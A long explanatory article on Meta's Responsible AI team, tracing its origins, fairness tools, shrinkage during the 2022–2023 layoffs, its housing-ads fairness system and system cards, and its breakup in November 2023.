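# Meta's 2023 "Year of Efficiency" Layoffs and the Responsible AI Team

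## The Responsible AI team and Meta's staff cuts of 2022 and 2023

Meta's Responsible AI team (RAI) looked for unfairness and other harms in the company's AI systems. Between November 2022 and the end of 2023, Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts, and over roughly the same period the team reportedly shrank from nearly 40 people to about 25. In November 2023, Meta split up the team, moving most of the remaining members to its generative AI group, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*.

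The layoffs are much better documented than events inside RAI. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg explained the cuts in memos that Meta published, and the company's quarterly results show their size. Most of what outsiders know about the team comes from unnamed employees who talked to reporters.

### What the team did

Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, placed RAI inside its AI organization. *Facebook's five pillars of Responsible AI* (Facebook, 2021) gave the team's goal as ensuring that the company's AI "benefits people and society", and grouped the work under privacy, fairness, robustness, transparency and accountability. Other teams did much of that work. For example, a separate "red team" attacked the company's moderation models to find their weak points, and an Instagram team had gone furthest in documenting how models worked. RAI worked mostly on fairness, but also did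 some work on documentation and an early framework for assessing the effects of AI products.

Its best-known tool was Fairness Flow. In *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, Kloumann and Tannen (2021) explained that a model can do well on average and still do badly for one group. Fairness Flow therefore splits a model's results by group and compares them, and it can run the same comparison on the human-labelled data from which a model learns. During India's 2019 general election, Facebook used it on a model that picked out political posts for human review. If the model had underrated the risk of posts in one language or region, fewer reviewers would have looked at them. Kloumann and Tannen acknowledged that the tool could not analyse every type of model and could only diagnose problems. The engineers who owned the model had to decide what to change.

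The Indian example comes from *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, a July 2020 report by outside auditors whom the company had allowed to examine its practices. The auditors described RAI as a mix of ethicists, social and political scientists, policy experts, AI researchers and engineers. Civil rights specialists also took part, some from outside RAI. In a January 2023 progress report, Meta (2023) called its separate Civil Rights Team "integral" to the work. The director of RAI signed that report with a deputy general counsel, the head of AI policy and the head of Meta's research laboratory.

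The auditors' main complaint was that Fairness Flow and its guidelines were voluntary. Some teams could not get them at all. From December 2019, product teams worried about bias or privacy could consult a small group of specialists, but this pilot was also voluntary. The auditors wanted such checks to be mandatory across the company. A year later, Facebook had begun to write fairness goals into the plans of product teams in its AI organization, and said it hoped eventually to require them everywhere.

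RAI was separate from the similarly named Responsible Innovation team. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reported that Meta disbanded that team, which had about two dozen people, in September 2022. The Responsible Innovation team dealt with all kinds of products, whether or not they used AI. In *Breadth & depth*, its co-founder Stewart (2021) compared it to a general practitioner because it saw product teams early in the design process, ran workshops on what might go wrong, and referred them to specialists, including people working on responsible uses of AI.

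Researchers at FAIR (Facebook AI Research), Meta's research laboratory, were there to advance AI, whereas the Responsible AI (RAI) team examined systems that other people had built or were about to release.

### Where it came from

RAI grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when it emerged that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team that would study how the company's algorithms affected society. Quiñonero Candela had joined Facebook in 2012, built early models for targeting ads, and then led the group that spread machine learning through the company's products.

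The team began in April 2018 as the five-person Society and AI Lab (SAIL). Its members hoped to write guidelines first, and later to evaluate the company's AI projects and stop those that broke the rules. The pilots that the auditors found two years later were still voluntary. Former employees told Hao that SAIL got few resources at first because its work did not help the company grow and sometimes hindered growth.

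In September 2018, as Republican politicians were accusing Facebook of bias against conservatives, Zuckerberg called Quiñonero Candela to a meeting about bias in the company's moderation models. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team received more money and staff. Hao argued that this focus suited Facebook because work on bias helped the company avoid regulation without affecting growth, and that it kept the team from working on misinformation and polarization. A Facebook spokesperson disputed that motive, saying the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

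Sources date the start of RAI to 2018, 2019 or 2020, mostly because the team changed its name. It started as SAIL in 2018 and became Responsible AI in 2020, when it merged with a team working on data privacy. VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook’s anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* uses the later name for the earlier group, crediting RAI with developing Fairness Flow in 2018. The 2019 date comes from Business Insider, through a Verge article reposted by AIPressRoom. It is harder to explain, since Hao describes no founding or merger that year.

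Quiñonero Candela led RAI's technical strategy until September 2021, according to his biography in AI Commons' *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*. In a farewell note quoted in The Org's *Meet The Team*, he called RAI "one of the core groups in the AI org". In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organization, which the new chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought had made it hard to turn research into products. According to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, RAI moved to Social Impact, a group that made tools for nonprofits, and FAIR moved to Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division. RAI was therefore no longer part of an AI organization when the layoffs began five months later.

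### The layoffs

In late October 2022, Meta was not yet planning mass layoffs. Meta (2022) reported that third-quarter revenue had fallen 4% from a year before, while costs had risen 19% and its workforce had grown 28%. In response, it planned to shrink some teams and keep others the same size, so that it would end 2023 with about as many employees as it already had.

Two weeks later, on 9 November, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its staff. Zuckerberg (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, took the blame for investing on the expectation that the pandemic's surge in online commerce would last. Instead, he wrote, online commerce had returned to its earlier trend, the economy had weakened, competition had grown, and Meta had lost some of the data it used to target ads. He wanted to move resources to a few priorities, namely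 the AI that recommends content, the advertising business and the metaverse. Every organization would lose people. Recruiting would be cut especially heavily, and the business teams would be restructured more than most.

On the earnings call of 1 February 2023, Zuckerberg named his management theme for 2023 the "Year of Efficiency". Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* records that he told investors the November layoff had been the beginning of this effort and not the end. He planned to remove some layers of middle management and cut projects that were performing poorly or not crucial, according to Bloomberg News' *Zuckerberg says Meta to cut some middle-management layers* (2023).

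The numbers followed on 14 March, in a memo titled *Update on Meta's Year of Efficiency*. Meta would cut about 10,000 more jobs and close about 5,000 posts that it had not yet filled. The layoffs came in three rounds:

| When | Who |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Recruiting |
| April 2023 | Technology groups |
| May 2023 | Business groups |

On the first-quarter earnings call, Zuckerberg confirmed that the first two rounds of layoffs were over and the third was still to come (AllMind, *Q1 2023 Meta Platforms Inc Earnings Call*). Axios' *Meta stock surges on revenue beat, upbeat guidance* (2023) quotes a company statement that Meta had "substantially completed" the planned layoffs by 30 June. Meta dispersed the RAI team more than four months later.

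### The reasoning of the March memo

The November memo had mostly been about money. In March, Zuckerberg also argued that a smaller company would work better. He had noticed that many things at Meta went faster after the first layoff, and he concluded that he had underestimated how much low-priority projects slowed the company down.

A project takes up more of a company's resources than the money spent on it directly. It needs a leader, who either has to come from another team or is a good engineer now spending the day managing. It also needs office space and equipment. Its staff need recruiters and human-resources support, so those departments grow and serve everyone else more slowly. Sometimes it duplicates another team's work, and senior people have to sort out the overlap. On this reasoning, Meta could gain by cancelling a project that brought in more than its direct costs.

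Zuckerberg also thought that each extra layer of management slowed decisions and the flow of information. Meta would therefore remove some layers and make many managers individual contributors. The remaining managers would have more direct reports, generally up to ten.

Zuckerberg also wanted to return Meta to a higher ratio of engineers to other roles. He acknowledged that the many experts Meta had hired from outside engineering improved its products. But each new group of experts had to deal with the product teams, which hired more non-engineers to handle the requests. Cutting only those coordinators would leave the product teams with more requests than they could handle, so he argued that the other groups had to shrink too. His one condition was that Meta keep meeting its "critical and legal obligations".

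Zuckerberg did not mention RAI in the memo, so any link between these criteria and the team is an inference, though a fairly strong one on the last point. RAI employed ethicists, social scientists and policy experts alongside its engineers, and much of its work was talking to product teams about their models. Zuckerberg wanted fewer people in those roles and less communication of that kind. RAI also had no product of its own. Its successes improved other teams' models, so it had no revenue or user numbers to set against its costs. SAIL's members had trouble winning support in 2018, which suggests that this weakness was there from the start.

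The condition about legal obligations would have protected only some of the work. In its January 2023 report, Meta described a system to spread housing ads more evenly across demographic groups, which it was building under a settlement with the US Department of Justice. Cancelling the system would have breached that settlement. No settlement is known to have required the voluntary fairness consultations.

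The criteria explain why a team like RAI was an easy candidate for cuts, but not how many people it lost to them. RAI also had engineers and researchers, whose share of the workforce Zuckerberg wanted to raise. The memo didn't determine who would be laid off, either. According to Meta's transcript of the second-quarter call, Zuckerberg said that "many teams chose to let people go", which implies that managers further down had a good deal of say.

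### What the cuts did to Meta's headcount

Meta's headcount fell by 19,997, or about 23%, from 87,314 at the end of September 2022 to 67,317 at the end of December 2023. Meta (2024) reported a 22% decline in its fourth-quarter 2023 results because it measured from December 2022, when it had 86,482 employees. The September figure is the better baseline for measuring the layoffs because it is the last quarterly count before they began.

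| Date | Employees | Laid-off staff still in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2022 | 87,314 | None; the layoffs had not begun |
| 31 December 2022 | 86,482 | Most of the November 2022 group |
| 31 March 2023 | 77,114 | Everyone affected by the 2023 layoffs |
| 30 June 2023 | 71,469 | About half of those affected by the 2023 layoffs |
| 30 September 2023 | 66,185 | Not given |
| 31 December 2023 | 67,317 | None; Meta had completed the layoffs |

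Meta's December 2022 headcount was down by only 832, seven weeks after the company had announced the loss of 11,000 jobs. People laid off in November lost access to most company systems the same day but stayed on the payroll through a notice period. Meta (2023) explained in its year-end results that the headcount still included "a substantial majority" of them and that they would leave it by the end of March. The quarterly release for March, in which Meta reported 77,114 employees, is thus the first to show the November layoff. It does not reflect the 2023 layoffs, even though the recruiting round had already begun. At the end of June, Meta was still counting about half of the people affected by those layoffs. Headcount reached its lowest point, 66,185, in the results that Meta (2023) published in October.

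The net fall is slightly smaller than the 21,000 announced cuts because headcount also reflects resignations and new hires. Meta was hiring again by the last quarter of 2023, when its workforce grew by 1,132. The company ended the year slightly smaller than it had been in September 2021, when it had 68,177 employees, according to Meta's *Announces New Financial Reporting Segment Structure Beginning in Fourth Quarter 2021*.

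## How the team shrank, and how its losses compare with other teams'

Meta broke up its central AI organization five months before its first mass layoff. In its announcement of 2 June 2022, Meta (2022) credited the plan to Jerome Pesenti, the vice president in charge of AI. The company returned ownership of its AI systems to the product groups, on condition that they invest in new techniques as well as existing systems.

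Most teams joined the groups that used their work. Those that worked on recommendations, advertising and protecting users went to product engineering, and the augmented-reality specialists went to Reality Labs. RAI's move to Social Impact, the nonprofit-tools group, did not fit this pattern, and Meta gave no reason for it in its announcement. Other groups owned most of the models that RAI was meant to examine, such as those that rank content or flag posts for review. Until June, RAI had shared an organization with many of the engineers who built those models.

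Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) described the change as an attempt to get AI used throughout the company, at a time when product teams were already doing more of the work themselves. Pesenti left in mid-June after a little over four years at Meta. Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, took charge of a new group to review the company's progress in AI.

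By then the two people who had set up RAI had also left their posts. Mike Schroepfer, who had asked for the team in 2018, told Facebook on 20 September 2021 that he planned to resign as chief technology officer, according to a company filing. He was to stay on as a senior fellow, recruiting technical staff and supporting the company's AI investments. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*.

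Andrew Bosworth, who had been running Reality Labs, succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer. Wagner (2021), in *Facebook chief technology officer Schroepfer to step down*, expected the change in 2022, while Fortune (2022) dated Schroepfer's exit to the end of 2021. A share-ownership filing from Meta (2022) shows that Bosworth had the job by 14 March 2022. A team without its own product probably depends more than most on senior people who value its work, but there is no direct evidence that RAI lost staff because of the turnover.

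Esteban Arcaute was RAI's director in March 2023 and led the team during at least part of the layoffs, but it is not clear when Arcaute took over. The Org's *Esteban Arcaute* lists two RAI jobs, senior director and technical engineering lead, and an earlier senior post in data science and data engineering at Meta. It gives July 2017 as the start of the engineering lead job, but the team did not exist then, so that is more likely to be when Arcaute joined the company.

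### Business Insider's headcount figures

Most of what is known about RAI's size comes from an October 2023 Business Insider article, and the figures here are taken from other outlets' summaries of it. Business Insider reportedly wrote that the team started with 30 people. A summary dated 8 October, *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost* (Pattnaik, 2023), gave later figures of nearly 40 and an estimated 25.

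The team had five members in April 2018, so Business Insider's starting figure must describe a later date. If that date is 2019, the founding year Business Insider reported, the team grew sixfold in its first year or two but added only about ten people after that. By October 2023 it was smaller than the starting figure.

If the team fell from 40 people to 25, it lost 15, or 37.5%. Both headcounts are approximate. If "nearly 40" meant 38, for example, the team lost 13 people, or 34%. But some outlets wrote that the team had halved. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* credited this to Business Insider. CoinGeek wrote that Meta had "pruned its RAI team by half" early in 2023, but gave no source for the figure.

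Halving a team of nearly 40 would leave about 20 people, not 25. The simplest explanation is that someone rounded a large loss up to a half and others repeated it. Both versions could also be right if about 20 people left and about five joined, but there is no report of such hiring. The figures of nearly 40 and about 25 are better to use because they are more specific and readers can check the arithmetic.

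Business Insider also described what remained as "a shell of a team". International Business Times UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* linked the phrase to a restructuring earlier in 2023 that included layoffs. The phrase is a judgement about the team's condition as well as its size. A team that keeps 25 of its 40 people can still do a lot, unless it has lost the people with particular skills or the authority to use them.

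### How people left

Meta laid off some members of RAI. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* dates those layoffs to 2023 but does not give a number. They most likely came in the April round, when Meta cut its technology groups, though this is less certain than it would be for an ordinary engineering team because RAI was part of Social Impact.

It is unknown how many of the 15 or so people were laid off, resigned or transferred. If nobody joined after the peak, layoffs can account for at most 15 people. Resignations alone can shrink a team when a company stops replacing people, and Meta said in October 2022 that it would add staff only in its highest priorities. The only departures that can be documented by name are those of Quiñonero Candela and Pesenti, who ran the wider AI organization. Both left before the mass layoffs.

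Transfers are a serious possibility because Meta told Fortune in March 2023 that it had moved to decentralize RAI the year before and that the team's staff now worked more closely with product design groups (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*). Meta may only have been describing the June 2022 reorganization, in which RAI moved as a unit. But if some members formally joined product teams, RAI's headcount would have fallen without anyone losing a job.

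The date of the peak is also unknown, and it matters for the same reason. If RAI had nearly 40 people in early 2022, some of them may have left because of the reorganization or the change of leaders. If it reached that size in the autumn, almost all of the decline happened during Meta's mass layoffs, though the timing would not show that the layoffs caused all of it.

Arcaute's only known public comment on the team's standing during the cuts appeared in the same Fortune article. Fortune had asked about a Financial Times report that Meta and other large companies had reduced their responsible AI teams. "Responsible A.I. continues to be a priority at Meta," Arcaute told Bove, adding that the company hoped to advance the responsible design and operation of AI systems. The article contains no staff numbers for RAI, and it appeared on 29 March, after Zuckerberg had announced the second wave of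 job cuts but before the technology groups learned who would go. Arcaute's statement is therefore poor evidence of the team's size, then or later in the year.

### RAI and the company as a whole

Meta's total headcount fell by 24% in the year to 30 September 2023. RAI shrank by 37.5%, about one and a half times as much, although its losses may have begun earlier.

RAI lost only four or five more people than an average team of its size. If it started with 40 people, it lost 15, compared with about ten at the company's rate. If it started with 38, it lost 13, compared with nine. One cancelled project or a few resignations could account for the difference.

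Zuckerberg aimed the cuts more at recruiting and business staff than at engineers, so technical teams may have shrunk by less than the company average of 24%. That average may therefore not be the right comparison for the Responsible AI team.

Meta's accounts also suggest that the cuts fell less heavily on technical staff. In the first nine months of 2023, Meta recorded $385 million in severance and related costs for research and development and $454 million for general and administrative functions, although research and development had about three times the total expenses. Expenses are only a rough guide to staff numbers, and these figures leave out severance that Meta had already recorded in 2022.

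RAI therefore probably fared worse relative to a typical engineering team than the company-wide figures suggest. But RAI also employed non-engineers, so a fair comparison would need loss figures for other mixed teams of about 40 people, which Meta has not published.

### The Responsible Innovation team and Probability

The Responsible Innovation team was the Meta team most similar to RAI, and it disappeared before RAI did. When Meta disbanded it in September 2022, the company said most members would move to other jobs but did not guarantee everyone a place. Taylor linked the decision to Meta's cost cutting. That July, after Meta's first fall in revenue since it went public, Zuckerberg had said teams were going to shrink.

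Six months later, Meta told Fortune that most of the former members were still at the company, working directly with product teams. If that is right, closing the team would have saved little in salaries, unless its members filled jobs Meta would otherwise have hired for. But Meta gave up a central group whose main job was to look for potential harms.

This makes the two teams hard to compare by headcount. Responsible Innovation lost all of its members when Meta disbanded it, but most of them kept working at the company. RAI lost over a third of its members and survived for another year, but nobody outside Meta knows how many of those who left the team stayed at the company.

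Meta's treatment of both teams could suggest that it was cutting back on ethics work in particular. The fate of a machine learning group called Probability is evidence against that explanation. VentureBeat reported that the November 2022 layoffs included this entire 50-person research team, which had no ethics remit. A researcher on the team gave this breakdown:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Bayesian modelling (statistical models that track uncertainty) | 19 |
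| AI for chip design and compilers (software that turns code into machine instructions) | 17 |
| Ranking and recommendations | 9 |
| Making machine learning more efficient | 5 |

The researcher also mentioned managers, so the full team may have been slightly larger than 50.

Probability's work was technical, and some of it concerned recommendations, which Zuckerberg had named as a priority on the day of the layoffs. Georgios Gousios, who worked there until February 2022, told VentureBeat that the group invented tools and methods to make other teams more efficient. These included software that helped engineers write code faster and find bugs. Gousios thought that more than 60% of the team had doctorates. Nantas Nardelli, a scientist at another company, said that such researchers tended to produce less flashy work that machine learning products might depend on in five to ten years.

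RAI and Probability both existed to improve other teams' systems, and their benefits were hard to measure or a long way off. A company that wanted quick savings could cut either team without withdrawing a product. That would explain RAI's losses at least as well as hostility to its work on ethics would.

| Group | Change in size | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|
| Meta as a whole | Down 24%, September 2022 to September 2023 | Layoffs and resignations, partly offset by hiring |
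| RAI | Nearly 40 to about 25, from an unknown date to October 2023 | Some laid off; the number is unknown |
| Responsible Innovation | About two dozen to none, September 2022 | Most moved to other jobs, according to Meta |
| Probability | 50 to none, November 2022 | Meta laid off the whole team |

Two comparison teams are too few to show whether ethics teams ran a greater risk of cuts, partly because both are extreme cases. Reporters write about teams that a company closes and seldom about those that lose few people or none. The layoffs on the Probability team show that Meta was willing to cut skilled AI researchers who did not work on ethics, but not how often it did so.

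Cuts at other companies give more reason to suspect that they did. By March 2023, according to Bove, Twitter had cut its ethical AI team, Amazon had laid off a similar unit at its streaming service Twitch, and Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team while cutting about 10,000 jobs. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it wanted to integrate responsible AI work directly with its product and design teams. Meta described its own changes in much the same way. The Financial Times also listed Google, which denied the report and said it was still investing in such teams.

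So many similar decisions within a few months are unlikely to be a coincidence. But all these companies were looking for savings, and their ethics teams may have been vulnerable for the same reason as RAI, which had no product or revenue. Bove did not compare their losses with those of other small research teams at the same companies, which would show whether the companies were targeting ethics work or cutting teams that brought in no money.

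### The California layoff filings

Meta's WARN notices, the filings that US employers must make before a mass layoff, would be a more direct measure of RAI's layoffs. Meta's California filings are unusually detailed and list each affected employee's job title, level and team. *Which teams at Meta were most affected by the 2022 layoffs?* (Talley and Zhang, 2023) analyses the California filings from the last quarter of 2022, which cover 2,746 people in six cities, or about a quarter of the 11,000 whom Meta laid off worldwide.

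RAI does not appear in the tables that Talley and Zhang published. Several other AI teams do:

| Team | Software engineers laid off | All employees laid off |
|---|---|---|
| AI Systems and Accelerated Platforms | 14 | 27 |
| AI Platform Team Group | 6 | 8 |
| AI Infrastructure Group | 6 | 6 |
| AI Research Group | 5 | 11 |

AI Systems and Accelerated Platforms lost more software engineers than any other team in the data. This is further evidence that working on AI did not protect people in the first layoff.

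RAI's absence from the published tables, however, doesn't show whether it lost staff. The filings contain 709 team names, and the tables show only a little over 60 of them. One table covers Instagram, another covers WhatsApp, and the third ranks teams that lost at least four software engineers. RAI could have lost three engineers and ten ethicists, researchers and policy specialists without appearing in the third table. Meta may also have listed RAI's staff under Social Impact, and the filings leave out anyone based outside California. Meta had laid off its entire Probability team, yet no team by that name appears in the tables either.

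The April 2023 data are closer to when RAI reportedly had its layoffs. In *Meta Apr 2023 Layoffs*, Talley and Zhang calculated that 6% of the Californians laid off worked on AI teams, compared with 15% in virtual and augmented reality. Managers were 39% of the total, up from 8% in the previous round, which fits Zuckerberg's plan to remove layers of management.

The 6% figure is AI teams' share of the people cut, not the share of AI staff who lost their jobs. Talley and Zhang do not say what proportion of Meta's Californian workforce worked on AI teams. If it was 10%, those teams lost proportionally fewer people than the rest of that workforce, but if it was 3%, they lost more. Talley and Zhang also do not list the teams they counted as AI, so they may not have counted a team inside Social Impact.

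The filings give a team for each affected employee, so the full records could show how many RAI members in California were laid off in each round, if Meta listed them under the team's own name. Talley and Zhang offer the complete dataset on request. It would still leave out RAI members in other states and countries, and everyone who resigned or moved to another team.

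## What happened to the team's work

As RAI shrank, its job reportedly became narrower. An insider told Business Insider that the team had turned from reducing the harm AI might do to compliance work required by laws, regulators or legal settlements. The Daily Upside quotes the insider as saying the new aim was "trying to make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again."

One unnamed person's remark is weak evidence of a shift, but Jerome Pesenti, the former head of Meta's AI organization, also described one. According to summaries of the Business Insider article, he dated it to 2022, under RAI's director, Esteban Arcaute. He thought it "reasonable", though not everyone welcomed it.

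If that date is right, the team's turn to compliance began before the 2023 layoffs, so those layoffs cannot have caused it. It probably began before the November 2022 layoff too, since Pesenti left Meta that June and would have known less about later events. The layoffs may still have pushed the team further in the same direction, because a smaller team with the same legal deadlines has less time for other work.

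The insider's "again" most likely refers to a case about housing ads, although Meta had also settled with civil rights organizations in 2019 over ad targeting. The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, and a court approved a settlement six days later. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that the algorithms choosing who saw housing ads relied partly on legally protected characteristics, such as race and sex. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the most the law then allowed. It also stopped using one targeting tool for housing ads and agreed to build a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who saw them.

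### The housing-ads system

RAI contributed to this system, which Meta named the Variance Reduction System, but how much is unclear. Miranda Bogen signed Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) as "Policy Manager, Responsible AI". Two days later Arcaute co-signed the January 2023 progress report, which listed the system among Meta's responsible AI efforts. However, Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a white paper that Bogen co-wrote, credits the company's work on fair advertising to several dozen people, including engineers, product managers, lawyers and the Civil Rights Team. RAI had about that many people at its peak, so many of those credited must have come from outside it.

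Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an ad, but an auction run by Meta determines who sees it. Whenever there is space for an ad, the auction picks the one with the highest total value, which depends on the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and a prediction of how likely the person is to respond. If the predictions are higher for one group, that group will tend to see the ad more often, even if the advertiser had no preference for that group.

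The new system tries to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, call the gap between them the variance. It is the smallest share of impressions (showings of the ad) that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of impressions − share of eligible audience|

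Here is an invented example, in which an ad for a flat could go to three groups:

| Group | Share of eligible audience | First 1,000 impressions | Next 1,000 impressions | Share of all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 620 | 420 | 52% |
| B | 30% | 240 | 330 | 28.5% |
| C | 20% | 140 | 250 | 19.5% |

After the first 1,000 impressions, group A is 12 percentage points above its eligible share, and groups B and C are each 6 points below theirs. The variance is half of 12 + 6 + 6, or 12%. The system then steers more of the next 1,000 impressions to B and C, and the variance falls to 2%.

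To do this, Meta first estimates the gender and racial makeup of the people who have seen the ad. It collects gender when people open an account, but estimates race from surnames and zip codes, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. A controller then receives the direction of each gap and a numerical summary of the person about to see an ad, but not that person's gender or race. Meta trained the controller on past data to recognize when raising an ad's bid would help close the gap. In the example, it would raise the bid more often for people whose summaries resembled those of users in groups B and C. The auction then runs as usual, and Meta periodically measures the audience again.

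Meta expanded this work during the layoffs. It launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to US employment and credit ads by 26 October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The Justice Department describes the settlement as covering housing ads, so the extension seems to have gone beyond what Meta was required to do. An outside reviewer confirmed twice in 2023 that the system met the agreed targets, and continued to issue reports until at least December 2024. When the targets were announced, the Justice Department said that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

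Meeting the targets does not necessarily give more people a chance to see a housing ad. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that the settlement counts impressions rather than people. In the example, group B needed 60 more impressions to reach its share of the first 1,000. Meta could supply them by showing the ad once to 60 people or ten times to six people. Upturn's *Evaluating Meta's Variance Reduction System* (2025) also raises the problem of discrimination against people with a particular combination of identities. Because the system measures gender and race separately, an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black users while reaching very few Black women.

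### System cards

System cards, Meta's public explanations of how individual AI systems rank or recommend content, are the main documented output from RAI's last year. The team had chosen the format by February 2022, after consulting outside experts. Meta (2022) explained that documenting one model at a time gives an incomplete picture, because a product may combine several models and use their results in different ways. Instagram's Equity team launched the pilot card, which covered how Instagram ranks posts in the feed.

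Meta published 22 system cards on 29 June 2023, two months after the layoffs in its technology groups. *Introducing 22 system cards that explain how AI powers experiences* (2023) lists 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram but does not mention RAI, so the team's role in this later work is less certain than its role in choosing the format. In September, Meta added two cards, one for systems that generate text and one for systems that generate images (*Building Generative AI Features Responsibly*, 2023).

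For example, Meta's card for the main Instagram feed, *Instagram Feed AI system* (June 2026 version), explains that the system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows and removes those that break the rules. A simple model picks about 700 of the most relevant. Other models then predict how the person will react, and the system scores about 500 posts and puts them in order. The card also tells users how to change what they see, such as by muting an account or switching to a chronological feed.

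Most of the rest of the card lists ten predictions and some of the signals behind each one. One prediction is how likely the user is to send a post in a direct message, based partly on whether the post is informative and how recent it is. Others include how long the user will spend on a post and whether the first post will keep them in the feed.

An outsider can use the card to check that the controls exist and do roughly what Meta says they do, and to learn something about what Meta is trying to predict. But the card does not give the weight of each prediction in the final score, so a reader cannot tell whether enjoying a post counts for more than spending a long time on it. It also does not include error rates or compare results for different groups of users. Fairness Flow, RAI's best-known tool, made that kind of comparison inside the company. The card is therefore of little use for finding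 the kind of unfairness RAI was set up to look for.

In 2022 Meta worried that publishing too much detail would help people attack or reverse-engineer its systems, and in 2023 it said that too much technical information could make the cards harder to understand. Social Media Today found many of the explanations "fairly generic and deliberately vague" and thought this was meant to stop people from gaming the rankings. These are reasonable grounds for keeping formulas off a page for ordinary users, but weaker grounds for not publishing fairness results elsewhere.

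Another complaint, reportedly in the Business Insider article, was that the cards took too long. The 22 cards came 16 months after the pilot. In that time Meta built internal tools to work out which models mattered most, settled on a common glossary and made the cards available in 22 languages. The layoffs may have slowed this work, but more than eight of the 16 months had passed before the first layoffs.

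The cards also show how hard it can be to separate compliance work from work the team chose to do. RAI picked the format as a voluntary project, but by the time the 22 cards came out, Meta was preparing for the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to be more open about how they work. The Mozilla Foundation saw the June announcements as gestures towards complying with the act. In August, *New Features and Additional Transparency Measures* (Clegg, 2023) presented Meta's new measures as part of meeting its regulatory obligations, and *Meta's Facebook, Instagram to offer new tools* (The Express Tribune, 2023) listed the cards among the steps Meta was taking to comply. The law may have helped the project survive the cuts.

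Meta still maintains at least some of the cards. It updated the Instagram feed card on 29 June 2026, a week after updating the Instagram Explore card (*Instagram Explore AI system*). Meta's index page *Our approach to explaining ranking*, dated 31 December 2023, lists 30 cards for ranking and recommendation systems, including all of the original 22 and new ones for Facebook Dating, Threads and the company's virtual-reality products.

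### Fewer staff or too little authority?

RAI had little control over its own work, according to International Business Times UK, and its proposals went through long negotiations before they took effect. It had to negotiate because other teams owned most of the systems it wanted to change.

This problem predated the layoffs. RAI's tools and consultations were already voluntary when the civil rights auditors examined them in 2020. In 2021 Meta said the job of RAI's fairness group was to work with product teams and help them make informed decisions. VentureBeat reported that the company, in a blog post about Fairness Flow that year, disputed Hao's claim that the team was "essentially irrelevant" to bigger problems such as misinformation and polarization. RAI was then still part of the central AI organization and had not been through a mass layoff.

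RAI's lack of authority probably limited its influence on products more than the loss of about 15 people did. With those people, the team could have negotiated over more systems at once, but product teams could still have turned it down. By contrast, the housing-ads settlement required Meta to change how it delivered ads whether or not its product teams agreed.

Staff numbers probably mattered more for work that did not need another team's approval, such as research papers and datasets. Losing people would also have made the team's lack of authority a bigger problem, because long negotiations take up a larger share of a small team's time. Meta has not published how many reviews RAI carried out each year or how often product teams followed its advice, which would help separate the two effects.

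### Did Meta drop any projects?

There is no public list of RAI projects that Meta cancelled. The best place to start looking for cancelled projects is the January 2023 progress report, which describes the previous year's work across several teams. The housing-ads system and the system cards continued, and so did a project on harmful associations, at least for a while. Harmful associations arise when a recommendation system puts two harmless pieces of content together in a way that insults a group of people. In a civil rights update that March, Meta (2023) said this work was continuing and that it had already made some changes to reduce the problem.

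Some of the other work is harder to trace. Meta had started a research project on Instagram that let people in the United States volunteer their race, with encryption that kept individual answers from the company. It had also proposed "method cards", which would tell engineers how to fix a model's shortcomings. A lack of later announcements about either would not mean that Meta had cancelled it, because a research project can finish and a company can keep using a method without writing about it again.

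The shift to compliance may also have kept the team from starting some projects. If RAI stopped looking for harms that no law covered, there would be no cancelled projects to find, because nobody at Meta would have raised the questions in the first place. The insider's account suggests that this happened but gives no examples.

In its public response to the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 20 October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team" and said the team worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. It gave no budget, staff numbers or list of current projects. Meta broke up the team the following month.

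## The November 2023 breakup and the explanations for it

On 18 November 2023, the technology news site The Information reported that Meta was breaking up RAI, citing an internal post. Kaur reported for Reuters that most of the team would join Generative AI, a product group formed that February. Meta did not answer Reuters at first, but a spokesperson then confirmed the move. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Reassigns Responsible AI Team to New Duties*, the rest would join AI infrastructure, which handles the computing systems behind Meta's models.

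Meta did not say how many people went to each group. If the team still had about 25 members, as Business Insider had reported the month before, "most" means at least 13 went to the Generative AI organization.

Meta broke up the team by reassigning its members, and no layoffs were reported as part of the move. By contrast, the team had lost members to layoffs earlier in the year, and when Meta ended its Responsible Innovation team in 2022, it did not guarantee everyone a job. Some RAI members may have resigned instead of taking their new posts, but nobody has reported how many.

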